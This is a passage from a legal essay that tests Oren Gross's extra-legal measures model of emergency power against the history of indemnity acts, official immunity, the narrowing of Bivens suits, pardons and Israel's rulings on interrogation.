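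Gross anticipated much of this. He acknowledged that officials might enjoy breaking the law and continue after the danger had passed, and he quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's 1928 warning about government lawbreaking: "Crime is contagious." He answered that an official who acts illegally takes a new personal risk each time, whereas one with a statutory emergency power can use it repeatedly without that risk. He therefore expected illegal acts to be rarer than acts under emergency laws.

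That answer treats each act separately, but officials watch what happens to one another. Suppose a president admits to an illegal measure and the public cheers. Police chiefs and intelligence officers across the country will then expect forgiveness too. In the table, if their estimate of *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the benefit that would persuade them to break the law falls from 16 to 4. In Gross's model, only a later refusal to ratify can reverse this effect.

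Gross's model also has a timing problem. He expects the official to explain herself after the crisis is over, which works for a single act such as an interrogation. It works badly for a programme that detains thousands of people for two years, because most of the harm will have happened before the public gives its verdict. Ackerman rejects retroactive approval for this kind of power, and his escalator requires the legislature to vote while the emergency lasts. But he still has to answer the shopping mall case. He too would forbid torture, so an investigator who used it during one of his emergencies would be in the same position as Gross's investigator.

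### Why anyone would confess

The model depends on officials admitting what they did, but Gross expects the police in the shopping mall to deny the torture or call it legal. He also gives good reasons why presidents seldom confess. Since Lincoln, they have found it more convenient to claim broad powers under the Constitution, and Congress has delegated so much emergency power by statute that they rarely need to admit acting without authority. Even Thomas Jefferson, whose ideas Gross draws on, made his best-known admission in a private letter.

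Events in the United States matched this prediction. In August 2002, months before Gross's article appeared, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and that necessity might excuse even torture. Their advice combined two of the defences that Gross expected the police to use, and it let officials approve brutal interrogation methods without admitting to a crime.

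An official might also hide an illegal act for the same reason that she committed it. Gross notes in a footnote that nothing in his model stops her from setting aside the duty to disclose. An official who would torture a suspected bomber to save thousands of people may also keep the torture secret if she thinks that publicity would help other bombers.

In the earlier example, with *p* at 0.7, an official who confesses faces an expected loss of 10. If an official who hides the act suffers the full sanction of 30 when discovered and nothing otherwise, officials will be tempted to hide it unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. A legislature could change this by punishing concealment more severely than the act itself. It could also refuse to indemnify anyone who did not come forward, but it would have to keep to that policy even when a popular official asked for an exception.

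Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, sees the model at work among states, whose governments have no international legislature to answer to. In April 2017, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airfield after the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. A year later, the United States, Britain and France attacked Syria together. According to Westbrook, most international lawyers thought both attacks violated the United Nations Charter. Ten states nevertheless endorsed the first attack in the Security Council the next day, and many governments supported the second without calling it lawful. Westbrook interprets this support as the community of states approving an illegal act in exceptional circumstances.

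The example supports the idea that people can approve of an act without calling it legal, but it gives much less reason to expect officials to admit that they broke the law. Britain maintained that the 2018 strikes were lawful, and neither the United States nor France admitted to breaking the Charter. Many of the states judging them were allies, and none of the three faced a serious penalty. If governments will not admit to breaking the law under those conditions, an interrogator who risks prison is unlikely to do so.

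Dyzenhaus sees some value in this reluctance. Officials who insist that they acted legally have to give legal reasons, which a court can test and sometimes reject. Gross worries that the reasons will stretch the law. Both effects are real, and which one prevails depends partly on whether anyone outside the government can read the legal advice. In 2002 nobody outside could, so the interrogators' lawyers had to persuade only the officials who had asked for their opinion.

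### A public that ratifies anything

Even if an official confesses, a frightened public may approve whatever she did. Gross admits that under his model the public could ratify any act, including one that undermines the constitution. He considers barring the public from overriding some rights, but decides that this would contradict a theory in which the people have the final say. He falls back on Judge Learned Hand, who said that liberty lives in people's hearts and that no constitution or court can save it once it has died there. Gross argues that if the public no longer cares about liberty, other models of emergency power will not help much either.

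This may be true of a country that has permanently given up on freedom. It is less convincing for one that is frightened for a year, or that cares deeply about the majority's freedom but very little about an unpopular minority's. In a passage Gross quotes, the legal scholar Henry Monaghan warned that the political process will almost invariably support a popular president who sacrifices such a minority's interests. The people most likely to suffer from an illegal measure may be too few to affect the vote, and foreigners usually cannot vote.

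Gross hopes that a legislature considering an indemnity after the crisis can judge the official's conduct without the pressure of the moment. The PATRIOT Act votes give him some support, since opposition in the House grew over four years, though not enough to defeat the law. But the official has to estimate her chances of being forgiven when she acts, while the people around her are also frightened and forgiveness looks likely. The threat of a calmer judgment years later may not deter her much.

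Roosevelt won re-election in November 1944, while tens of thousands of Japanese Americans were still in camps. By Gross's standards, the result did not ratify their detention, because Roosevelt never admitted that it was illegal and the election was about other things. He would probably have won even if he had admitted it.

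## Ratification after the event: indemnity acts and their record

For centuries before Gross proposed his extra-legal measures model, legislatures retroactively approved illegal acts by officials, most often by passing an act of indemnity. His model can therefore be tested by examining how often officials confessed, how often legislatures refused to approve their acts, and what their victims received.

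A legislature can use a ratifying statute to excuse the official, pay the damages she owes, or make her act lawful retroactively. The victim keeps her claim if the legislature pays the damages, but usually loses it in the other two cases. Gross thinks that popular approval after a grave crisis might even amount to an informal constitutional amendment.

### Captain Little and the *Flying Fish*

In 1799 the United States and France were fighting an undeclared war at sea. An act of Congress of 9 February banned American ships from trading with French territory. Section 5 let the president order the navy to stop American ships on the high seas and seize any that were sailing to a French port. It did not cover ships returning from one, which made the ban easy to evade. President John Adams's administration sent the act to naval commanders with a wider order to watch for American ships disguised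 with Danish or other foreign papers and "bound to or from French ports".

On 2 December Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish* near Hispaniola. The ship had carried dry goods from the Danish island of St Thomas to Jérémie, a port under French rule, and was returning with coffee. Little suspected that it was American, partly because the master spoke English with an American accent, but the owner was a Prussian who lived on St Thomas. The act would not have allowed Little to seize the ship even if it had been American, because it was leaving a French port.

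The district court returned the ship but refused damages because Little had good reason for his suspicion. The circuit court awarded the owner $8,504, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had first wanted to excuse an officer who obeyed orders and leave the owner to seek compensation from the government, but his colleagues changed his mind. He wrote that the president's instructions could not "legalize an act which without those instructions would have been a plain trespass". Marshall thought Adams might have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had been silent. But Congress had authorized seizing ships sailing in one direction, and Marshall held that this ruled out seizing ships sailing in the other.

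On 17 January 1807 Congress directed the Treasury to pay the damages, interest and charges. The act, printed in *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*, is one sentence long and contains no praise for the capture or statement that it was lawful.

Gross treats this as his model at work. Little risked losing in court and then being refused by Congress, and Gross says that reimbursement was far from certain. But *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt 2010) examines officers' petitions to Congress before the Civil War and finds that indemnification was "relatively routine". Courts ruled on legality, and Congress decided which officers deserved to have their damages paid. If Congress usually paid, an officer had less to fear than Gross supposes, although Little still waited almost three years after the judgment. Little also followed an order that turned out to be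 illegal, rather than knowingly breaking the law and confessing.

### What Jefferson wrote and what he did

Thomas Jefferson was president when Congress reimbursed Little, and he had already set out a theory of ratification. In April 1803 his envoys had agreed to buy Louisiana from France for $15 million, more than the federal government spent in a year. He believed the Constitution gave the government no power to acquire foreign territory. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Breckinridge*, written to a Kentucky senator, he called the purchase "an act beyond the Constitution". He wrote that Congress should pay for it and then ask the nation for a constitutional amendment approving it. He compared himself to a guardian who invests his ward's money in neighbouring land and tells the ward, when he comes of age, that he is free to disown the purchase. Jefferson expected the nation's "act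 of indemnity" to strengthen the Constitution by marking its limits more clearly.

That was on 12 August. Six days later Jefferson wrote to James Madison, his secretary of state, that "the less we say about constitutional difficulties respecting Louisiana the better", in a letter that *August 18, 1803* reproduces. The Senate approved the treaty in October, Congress voted the money, and Jefferson dropped the amendment, so he never admitted to the nation that he had acted without authority, as the guardian in his comparison admits to the ward.

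In 1807, after a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake*, Jefferson acted more in line with what he had preached. Fearing war, he bought munitions with money that Congress had not appropriated. He then explained this to Congress and asked for its approval, and Congress gave it. This is probably the closest American example of what Gross proposes, but it was an easy case because Jefferson had spent public money without permission and had not locked up or injured anybody.

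*Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* (1810) turned these experiences into a general rule. Jefferson held that obeying written law is a high duty, but saving the country is a higher one. An officer who breaks the law for that purpose does so "at his own peril" and must rely on the justice of his country. Jefferson confined the rule to officers with great responsibilities on great occasions. Minor officials should follow even imperfect laws, because the example of breaking them would do more harm than following them.

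Jefferson also insisted that people judge the officer by what he knew at the time. He was thinking of General James Wilkinson, who had arrested supposed followers of Aaron Burr, the former vice-president, in New Orleans and sent them to Washington, although the law entitled them to a trial where they were. Wilkinson expected a British fleet to arrive, though officials in Washington knew that none was coming. Jefferson's standard is fair to an honest officer. But Gross wants officials to fear being condemned in hindsight, and this standard removes that fear for an officer who acts on a false alarm he believed.

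Congress was less forgiving than Jefferson. In January 1807 the Senate quickly passed a bill to suspend habeas corpus for three months, which would have helped keep Wilkinson's prisoners in custody. The House rejected it by 113 votes to 19, and the following month the Supreme Court released two of the men.

### Jackson's fine

General Andrew Jackson imposed martial law on New Orleans in December 1814, defeated the British outside the city on 8 January, and then kept martial law in force for another two months. When Louis Louaillier, a state legislator, criticised this in a newspaper, Jackson jailed him. Judge Dominick Hall issued a writ of habeas corpus for Louaillier, and Jackson jailed the judge as well. After news of peace arrived, Hall fined Jackson $1,000 for contempt of court, which Jackson paid himself. Gross reports that President Madison refused to ratify what Jackson had done.

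The refusal lasted 29 years, until Congress refunded the fine with interest in 1844, according to Oxford University Press' *United States v. Jackson*. Jackson, who by then had served two terms as president and was close to death, had campaigned for the refund. Historia Obscura's *Andrew Jackson's Fine and the Place of Martial Law in American Politics* (2014) quotes the historian Matthew Warshauer, who found that Jackson wanted it as a statement about the legitimacy of violating the Constitution in an emergency.

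Congress disagreed about what a refund to Jackson would mean. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended a refund bill to avoid the "possible inference" that the Senate accepted an officer's authority to declare martial law. The Congressional Globe records a House supporter arguing that Jackson had not violated the Constitution, because necessity had authorised him. Members could therefore vote for the same payment either to forgive Jackson or to vindicate him. The long delay also suggests that a refusal is less final than Gross's model requires, at least for an official who becomes popular enough to ask again.

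### Lincoln and Congress

When the Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not in session. Abraham Lincoln called it back for 4 July and in the meantime blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, spent money without an appropriation and let commanders suspend habeas corpus. He told Congress that his measures, "whether strictly legal or not", had met a popular demand and a public necessity, and that he trusted Congress to ratify them.

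That falls short of a full admission of illegality, and Lincoln made no such admission at all about suspending habeas corpus. He argued that the suspension broke no law, since the Constitution permits it during a rebellion without saying who may order it. In 1864 he went further and wrote that measures otherwise unconstitutional "might become lawful" if they were indispensable to preserving the nation. If he was right, such measures are already lawful and a legislature does not need to ratify them.

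Congress ratified only some of Lincoln's orders. A resolution printed in Civil War Encyclopedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861* would have declared all the orders it listed legal, including one that allowed a commander in Florida to suspend habeas corpus, but it never passed. On 6 August Congress instead added a section to a bill on soldiers' pay. The section approved the president's orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers as if Congress had authorised them in advance, but did not mention habeas corpus. Refusing to approve the military orders was hardly practical by then, because the new regiments already existed and the Union had lost its first major battle two weeks earlier.

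Owners of ships seized under the blockade argued that Congress could not legalise a capture after it had happened. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in the *Prize Cases* (1863). The majority held that Lincoln had needed no approval and that the August act would have cured any defect. The dissenters answered that a later vote could not validate a capture that was void when the navy made it.

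Civilians whom the army had arrested also sued. In March 1863 Congress passed *An Act relating to Habeas Corpus*, which authorised the president to suspend the writ for the rest of the rebellion but left open whether he had needed permission to do so before. According to the summary in the *Index* to the statutes of those years, the act also made any order of the president a defence for officers whom prisoners sued for false arrest. Little had to pay even though he had obeyed a president's order, but sixty years later such an order was enough to defeat a prisoner's claim.

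### Dicey and the British practice

Britain's constitution does not prevent Parliament from passing retrospective laws. After the bad harvest of 1766, while Parliament was in recess, the government used a royal order to ban wheat exports that a statute allowed. Ministers at first claimed that necessity made the ban lawful, but their opponents disagreed. Parliament then passed an act stating that the order had no legal justification but had been necessary for the public's safety. The act protected the people who had advised or enforced the ban and stopped merchants from suing them.

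A. V. Dicey gave the classic defence of indemnity acts in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). He held that ministers are subject to the ordinary law like anyone else, but that during an invasion or a violent disturbance they may have to break it "for the sake of legality itself". In that case they should break it and ask Parliament for an act of indemnity. This gives the government the discretion that kings once claimed as prerogative, but makes ministers depend on Parliament for protection. Dicey thought this would restrain them, because an official cannot know beforehand whether Parliament will pass an act or what it will cover. He believed that the act of 1801, which protected officials who had arrested suspected traitors, would not have protected anyone who had a political prisoner killed.

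An Irish case partly supports Dicey. Thomas Judkin-Fitzgerald, the sheriff of Tipperary, had a teacher named Wright brutally flogged during the rebellion of 1798, apparently because of a harmless note in French that the sheriff could not read. The Irish Parliament had already passed an indemnity act, but the judges read it as covering only officials who had made some proper inquiry, and a jury awarded Wright £500. Judkin-Fitzgerald petitioned Parliament, which then passed a broader act.

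The weakness in Dicey's account is that a British government normally controls the House of Commons. The ministers who need an indemnity lead the majority that grants it, so they may have little doubt that they will receive it.

### Governor Eyre

In October 1865 a protest at Morant Bay in Jamaica turned into a riot in which the crowd killed about twenty people. Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law in the surrounding county. Over the next month his forces killed more than 400 people, flogged about 600 and burned about 1,000 houses. George William Gordon, a member of the colony's assembly and a critic of Eyre, was in Kingston, where martial law did not apply. Eyre had him arrested and taken to Morant Bay, where he was court-martialed and hanged.

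The Jamaican assembly passed an indemnity act within weeks of the Morant Bay rebellion of 1865. Governor Edward Eyre, whose own conduct the act protected, gave the assent that made it law. The British government could have disallowed the act but let it stand, although it dismissed Eyre after a royal commission found the punishments under martial law excessive. A committee chaired by John Stuart Mill tried to have him prosecuted for murder but could not get him to trial.

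Alexander Phillips, one of the men who had been flogged, sued Eyre in England for assault and false imprisonment. He argued that a colonial statute could not take away his right to sue in an English court, and that Eyre should not benefit from an act he had helped to make. The judges ruled against him in *Phillips v Eyre* (1870). Justice Willes accepted that retrospective laws are usually objectionable, but thought that a legislature might reasonably protect someone who had acted in good faith to suppress a rebellion. Because the act had made Eyre's conduct lawful in Jamaica, Phillips had no claim in England. The British government paid Eyre's legal costs in 1872.

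Neither Dicey's theory nor Gross's fits this case well. The assembly was choosing between its own governor and poor black Jamaicans, very few of whom could vote. It acted while people were still frightened, and Eyre never admitted to breaking the law.

### Indemnity with compensation

A legislature can protect officials from lawsuits and still compensate the people they wronged, as Britain's did after the First World War. The Indemnity Act 1920 barred most lawsuits over acts officials had done in good faith for the defence of the country during the war. It also entitled people whose property the government had taken to compensation for their direct losses. Three months earlier, the House of Lords had ruled that the government must compensate the owners of a London hotel it had requisitioned, so ministers knew the courts would not let them take property without compensation.

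In March 1923 the home secretary had about a hundred Irish republicans arrested in Britain and shipped to Dublin, where the new Irish government interned them. The Court of Appeal held in May that he had no power to do this. Parliament indemnified him within weeks, so the officials were as well protected as Eyre had been. But the same act set up a tribunal to compensate the men, which left them much better off than Phillips.

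### South Africa

In January 1914 Jan Smuts, then a South African minister, had nine strike leaders put on a ship to Britain before a court could stop him. He was unusually open about it, telling parliament that he had acted without legal power and asking for an indemnity, which it passed. But in March voters in the Transvaal, where the strike had been centred, gave the Labour Party control of the provincial council.

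Under apartheid, indemnity became a routine part of policing. At Sharpeville on 21 March 1960, police fired on a crowd protesting the laws that made black South Africans carry passes, and killed 69 people. Victims and their families brought claims. In 1961 Parliament passed an Indemnity Act, backdated to the day of the shooting, that barred lawsuits and prosecutions over acts done in good faith to restore order. It passed a similar act in 1977, backdated to the first day of the Soweto uprising, in which police had killed hundreds. Black South Africans, who made up most of the population and nearly all of the victims, could not vote for the parliament that passed these acts.

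By then police officers could reasonably expect an indemnity. From 1985 the government's emergency regulations gave them immunity in advance for acts in good faith, which removed what remained of the uncertainty that Dicey and Gross rely on.

### Interrogation and surveillance after September 11

The United States passed three immunity measures between 2005 and 2008, two for interrogators and one for telephone companies. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 gave American personnel a defence if they had used officially authorised interrogation methods on suspected foreign terrorists and did not know, and could not have been expected to know, that the methods were unlawful. Relying on a lawyer's advice counted in their favour. In 2006 the Military Commissions Act backdated this defence to 11 September 2001. It also retrospectively narrowed the law on war crimes and barred foreign detainees from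 suing over their treatment. The Senate passed it by 65 votes to 34 and the House by 250 to 170.

This defence works against Gross's model. It protects an interrogator who believed what the Justice Department's secret memos said about torture. Gross's investigator, who knows that torture is illegal and admits to using it, cannot claim the defence. An official who wants protection therefore has good reason to deny knowingly breaking the law.

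The surveillance measure came closer to failing. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the government had been intercepting Americans' international communications without the warrants that a 1978 statute required. Customers brought about forty lawsuits against companies that had allegedly helped. President George W. Bush asked Congress to end the suits, but in March 2008 the House passed a surveillance bill without the immunity he wanted, by 213 votes to 197. In June the House accepted immunity by passing the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received written assurance that the programme was lawful. The attorney general could keep the details secret. Courts dismissed the cases, and the customers received no compensation.

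### Refusals

| Case | Did officials admit acting illegally? | Could the legislature have refused? | Did victims receive money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British wheat ban, 1766 | Only under pressure | Doubtful | No |
| *Flying Fish*, 1799 | No; a court ruled on it | Yes, though it usually paid | Yes |
| Louisiana, 1803 | Only in private letters | Yes | No individual claims at issue |
| Jackson, 1815 | No | Yes; the refund took 29 years | No |
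| Lincoln, 1861–63 | Partly | Yes on habeas corpus, hardly on the army | No |
| Eyre, 1865 | No | Barely | No |
| Irish deportations, 1923 | No; a court ruled on it | Doubtful | Yes |
| South Africa, 1961 and 1977 | No | No | No right to damages |
| US interrogation, 2005–06 | No | Yes, but only narrowly | No |
| US surveillance, 2008 | No | Yes; the House held out for months | No |

Legislatures have rarely refused indemnity outright, but they have often narrowed it, delayed it or attached conditions. They were most likely to do so when the official's allies did not control both chambers. Officials were even less likely to admit voluntarily that they had broken the law when they had hurt identifiable people, and Smuts is the main exception.

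Recent measures have not made admissions more likely. In August 2025 Peru's president, Dina Boluarte, signed an amnesty for soldiers, police and members of village defence committees accused of crimes in the state's war against the Shining Path and other insurgents between 1980 and 2000. The amnesty does not require them to say what they did. By contrast, in 2023 Britain offered immunity for crimes in the Northern Ireland conflict to people who gave a truthful account to a commission. A Belfast court ruled in February 2024, before anyone had received immunity, that the offer breached victims' human rights. In October 2025 the British government introduced a bill to replace the scheme.

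South Africa made the most serious attempt to exchange immunity for the truth. A 1995 statute let people who had committed political crimes during the apartheid era apply for amnesty to a committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Each applicant had to make a full disclosure and show a political motive. Of 7,112 applicants, the committee granted amnesty to 849 and refused 5,392. Most of those it refused were ordinary prisoners who could not show a political motive, so the totals overstate how strict it was with officials. The law barred victims from suing anyone who received amnesty, but the state later paid R30,000 to each victim the commission had recognised.

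The committee refused amnesty to some officials because it did not believe them. They included former security policemen who had interrogated Steve Biko, the anti-apartheid leader who died in custody in September 1977. The policemen admitted to a scuffle but denied killing him deliberately. In 2003 prosecutors announced that they would not charge the policemen.

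## Personal liability when ratification fails

Refusing to ratify an illegal act restrains officials only if someone then holds them liable for it. Steve Biko's interrogators were denied amnesty but stayed free. In the United States, an official who breaks the law without winning approval now faces much less personal risk than Captain Little did in 1799.

### From trespass suits to qualified immunity

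In the early republic, a person wronged by a federal officer could sue the officer for trespass, as he might sue a neighbour. Neither orders nor good faith protected Little. But the courts made some allowance for emergencies. During the Mexican War, Colonel David Mitchell seized the goods of Manuel Harmony, a trader travelling with the American army. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), the Supreme Court agreed that an officer may take private property in the face of immediate danger, and that judges should assess the danger as it appeared to him at the time. But it thought the risk of the enemy capturing Harmony's goods was too remote, and it upheld an award of more than $90,000. Congress later covered Mitchell's loss.

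That kind of suit has almost disappeared. In 1959 the Supreme Court gave federal officials absolute immunity from it for most acts in the line of duty, and in 1988 Congress made the United States the defendant in place of its employees. The victim can now claim from the Treasury under the Federal Tort Claims Act, and the official pays nothing even if the victim wins. The Act excludes injuries suffered abroad and harm caused by policy decisions. A victim who wants to hold the official personally liable usually has to show a violation of the Constitution.

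Officials then have a defence called qualified immunity. Its modern form comes from a 1982 case in which Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force analyst, accused two of President Nixon's aides of conspiring to have him dismissed. The National Constitution Center's *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* excerpts the opinion, in which Justice Lewis Powell wrote that officials are liable only if they violate "clearly established" rights that a reasonable person would have known about. The Court also stopped asking whether the official had acted with malice, so that judges could dismiss weak claims before the expense of a trial.

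In theory, this immunity would not protect Gross's investigator in the shopping mall. LSU's *The Clearly Established Rights Test* notes that, under a 1986 ruling, officials who "knowingly violate the law" cannot claim it. In practice, judges ask how clear the law was on facts like those before them, and emergencies tend to produce new facts. José Padilla, an American citizen whom the military held for more than three years as an enemy combatant, sued John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer who had helped write the secret memos on interrogation. A federal appeals court ruled for Yoo in 2012, holding that in 2001–03 the law had not clearly established that the treatment Padilla described was torture.

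Clear rights may not be enough to overcome an official's immunity. *Qualified Immunity After Ziglar v. Abbasi* (Wells, 2018) criticises a 2017 case in which the rights were clearly established but the Supreme Court granted immunity because other legal questions were unsettled.

Officials who lose or settle rarely pay out of their own pockets. The legal scholars James Pfander, Alexander Reinert and Joanna Schwartz studied about 170 successful constitutional claims against federal prison staff over a decade. Employees or their insurers contributed in fewer than one case in twenty, and the government paid more than 99 per cent of the money. Plaintiffs typically agreed to drop claims against individuals in return for a payment from the Treasury. Officials have no legal right to have the government pay for them, but on these figures they can expect it to.

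### The decline of *Bivens*

Congress passed a law in 1871 that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights, but it has never passed a comparable law for federal officials. The Supreme Court allowed such a suit without one in *Bivens* (1971), when it let Webster Bivens sue the federal narcotics agents who had searched his home without a warrant. It allowed two more kinds of claim, in 1979 and 1980. Since then it has refused more than ten times to allow others, by its own count in *Goldey v. Fields* (2025).

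One of those refusals, *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), dealt directly with emergency action. After September 11 the government detained hundreds of foreigners, many of them Muslim, and some later sued the attorney general and other senior officials over the harsh conditions of their detention. The Court rejected most of their claims. It reasoned that senior officials facing damages "might refrain from taking urgent and lawful action in a time of crisis" (quoted by Sotomayor (2022) in *Egbert v. Boule*). The Court therefore treated the emergency as a reason to remove liability, whereas Gross's model depends on liability most in an emergency.

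*Egbert* began at an inn on the Canadian border, where the owner, Robert Boule, told a Border Patrol agent to leave his property. By Boule's account, the agent threw him to the ground and, after he complained, prompted a tax audit of his business. The Court held in 2022 that Boule could not sue the agent for damages. Wasserman explains in *Court constricts, even if it does not quite eliminate, damages actions* that judges must now ask whether there is any rational reason to think Congress is better suited to decide if such suits should exist. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that the answer will always be yes.

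The majority also thought the Border Patrol's internal complaints procedure was an adequate substitute, though Boule had no right to take part in it, no court could review the outcome, and the procedure could not compensate him. Sotomayor, dissenting in part, pointed out that the agency's own investigators had found that the agent was not fully honest with them, which was serious enough to justify removing him.

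An official may now escape a suit even if qualified immunity would not have protected him. Reason's *Supreme Court Makes It Effectively Impossible To Sue Federal Cops* (2022) describes two such cases. In one, a police officer on a federal task force was accused of inventing a sex-trafficking ring and jailing a teenage girl for two years. In the other, a Homeland Security agent allegedly tried to shoot a man in a dispute with the agent's son. Lower courts agreed that the alleged conduct broke clearly established law but dismissed both claims because *Bivens* did not cover them.

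The Supreme Court may now restrict *Bivens* suits further or end them. In June 2026 it ruled for the technology company Cisco in a case about foreign human-rights abuses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cisco Slams The Door on ATS, and Perhaps All Other, Implied Causes* (2026) concluded from the ruling that *Bivens* was "on borrowed time". On 9 November the justices heard *Nielsen v. Watanabe*, in which a prisoner with a broken tailbone is suing the nurse who gave him over-the-counter painkillers. According to California Political Review's *Supreme Court could bar most victims from suing federal agents* (2026), the six conservative justices seemed divided only over whether to narrow these suits or end them. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh leaned towards keeping the old rulings without extending them.

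Mary Hampton Mason, who spent nearly 35 years at the Justice Department, thinks ending these suits would at least be honest. In Montana Public Radio's *Supreme Court weighs effort to shield federal law enforcement as ICE* (2026), she said that out of thousands of cases in twenty years, she knew of only one judgment for plaintiffs that had survived appeal. Watanabe's supporters reply that this leaves out settlements, and the prison study supports them. But a settlement paid by the Treasury compensates the victim and does little to deter the next official. Congress could restore the suits by statute, and the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court considers whether to bar victims from suing federal agents* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators have proposed a bill to do so.

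### Prosecution and pardons

Federal officials can still go to prison for their crimes, but a president now has strong protection from prosecution. Prosecutors charged Trump, after he left office, with trying to overturn the 2020 election. On 1 July 2024, in *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a president has absolute immunity when he uses powers that the Constitution gives only to him, such as the pardon power. For his other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that a charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority and functions. He has no immunity for unofficial acts. Judges may not consider his motives when deciding whether an act was official.

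A president's illegal order to soldiers or intelligence officers in an emergency would almost certainly count as official. If the public refused to approve it, a prosecutor would have to overcome the presumption of immunity before a jury could hear the case. The Court barred prosecutors from using immune acts as evidence and said that most of a president's public statements are likely to be official, so even a televised confession might be inadmissible. Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president could order the navy to assassinate a rival and be immune. Roberts dismissed such examples as extreme and thought the more realistic danger was a president who hesitates for fear of prosecution.

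The ruling does not cover the people who carry out the order, but the president can pardon them. A pardon covers only federal crimes already committed, though the president can grant it before charges are filed. On 24 December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six officials involved in the Iran-Contra affair, in which Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels. One, the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, was due to stand trial in less than two weeks. Bush had been vice-president during the affair, and Weinberger's notes were relevant to what Bush had known.

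Gross counts a pardon as one way to forgive an official. But a pardon is weak evidence of public approval when the president who grants it also ordered the illegal act. He cannot pardon a crime in advance, but he can let his subordinates know that he will pardon them afterward, and they then have little reason to worry about what the public thinks.

### What remains

Pardons do not apply to impeachment, which can remove an official and bar him from future office but cannot imprison or fine him. Conviction needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 loyal senators can keep a president in office, just as they can sustain his veto. The Senate has tried three presidents and convicted none. Voters can punish a president only if he can run again, and they can punish appointed officials only through the president who appointed them. Trump's federal case ended after he won the 2024 election, because the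 Justice Department does not prosecute a sitting president.

State prosecution is more promising because a president cannot pardon state crimes such as murder, assault and kidnapping. But a federal officer can move the case to a federal court and claim immunity if federal law authorised what he did and he reasonably thought it necessary. In 1997 an Idaho county charged an FBI sniper, Lon Horiuchi, with manslaughter for killing a woman during the siege at Ruby Ridge. A federal appeals court voted six to five in 2001 to let the case proceed, but a newly elected prosecutor promptly dropped it. Georgia charged Trump and eighteen others over the 2020 election, but a court disqualified the district attorney, and her replacement dropped the case in November 2025. State prosecutors may also need evidence that federal agencies hold. The Los Angeles Times reports that the parents of Alex Pretti, a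 nurse whom federal officers killed in Minneapolis in January 2026, say the government is shielding those involved.

Foreign courts can try officials whose own government will not prosecute them. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, nearly all of them CIA employees, for abducting an Egyptian cleric from a Milan street. It tried them in their absence, and none went to prison in Italy. The convictions mainly made it risky for them to travel in Europe.

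### Israel's interrogators

On 6 September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court adopted rules close to the ones Gross later proposed. Interrogators from the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had been shaking Palestinian suspects violently, tying them to small tilted chairs and depriving them of sleep. A government commission had approved "moderate" physical pressure in 1987, on the theory that the criminal law's defence of necessity permitted it. The Court unanimously rejected that theory. It held that necessity may excuse a person who has reacted to a sudden danger, but cannot give an agency standing authority to use force. Only the Knesset could grant that authority, and it has not done so.

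The judges left two ways for an interrogator who used force to stop a bomb to avoid punishment. He could plead necessity at his trial, and the attorney general could set out when he would decline to prosecute. The necessity defense is more generous than Gross's model, because an interrogator who proves necessity has committed no crime, whereas the investigator in Gross's model has broken the law and needs forgiveness.

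The second has mattered more. The attorney general issued guidelines within weeks, and the Shin Bet later made rules about which senior officers an interrogator must consult before using force. Critics argued that these rules amounted to the advance permission the Court had forbidden. In 2017 and 2018 the Court refused to order criminal investigations in two cases in which the state acknowledged that interrogators had used "special" methods. In the 2018 case, it also accepted that an attack does not have to be imminent if the need for information is immediate.

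By the early 2020s the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the 1999 case, counted more than 1,300 complaints against Shin Bet interrogators since 2001, which had led to two criminal investigations and no indictments. A complaint is not proof, and the count comes from a campaigning organisation. But no interrogator had been forced to argue necessity at a criminal trial, where a judge would have tested the defence against the evidence.

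The judgment still seems to have reduced the use of force. B'Tselem, an Israeli human-rights group, estimated in 1998 that the Shin Bet was torturing at least 850 Palestinians a year. In 2002 a senior Shin Bet official told the newspaper *Haaretz* that interrogators had used exceptional methods on 90 people since the ruling. The second figure is the agency's own and probably based on a narrower definition, but the gap is large. Since nobody was going to prison, the agency more likely gave up routine violence because the Court had declared it illegal than because interrogators feared prison. It probably kept force for cases in which it expected the attorney general to agree.

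An official who fears only the sanction is easier to tempt. In the earlier example of the deterrence inequality, with an expected benefit of 10 and a fixed cost of 1, the public's verdict can affect her decision only if the expected sanction after a failed ratification is above 9. That expected sanction can fall below 9 even if the penalty stays the same. If officials who fail to win ratification suffer a sanction of 30 only one time in six, the expected sanction is 5, and they will act whatever the chance of ratification.

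### Officials who are too cautious

American judges have reduced the sanction partly because they think a high one does harm. Powell wrote in 1982 that fear of being sued could "dampen the ardor" of all but the most resolute or irresponsible officials. The legal scholar Peter Schuck made this argument in economic terms in *Suing Government* (1983). An official who acts boldly bears the consequences if she is wrong, while the public receives most of the benefit if she is right. So she will avoid some actions that are worth taking, including lawful ones close to the legal limit.

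Some evidence supports this. In August 2001 an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator in New York that he could not join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack one of the September 11 planes two weeks later. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the officials had misunderstood the rules, which would have allowed the investigator to take part. In 2004 the CIA's director, George Tenet, suspended the agency's harshest interrogation methods while he sought new legal assurances. By 2006 CIA officers were buying insurance against legal costs.

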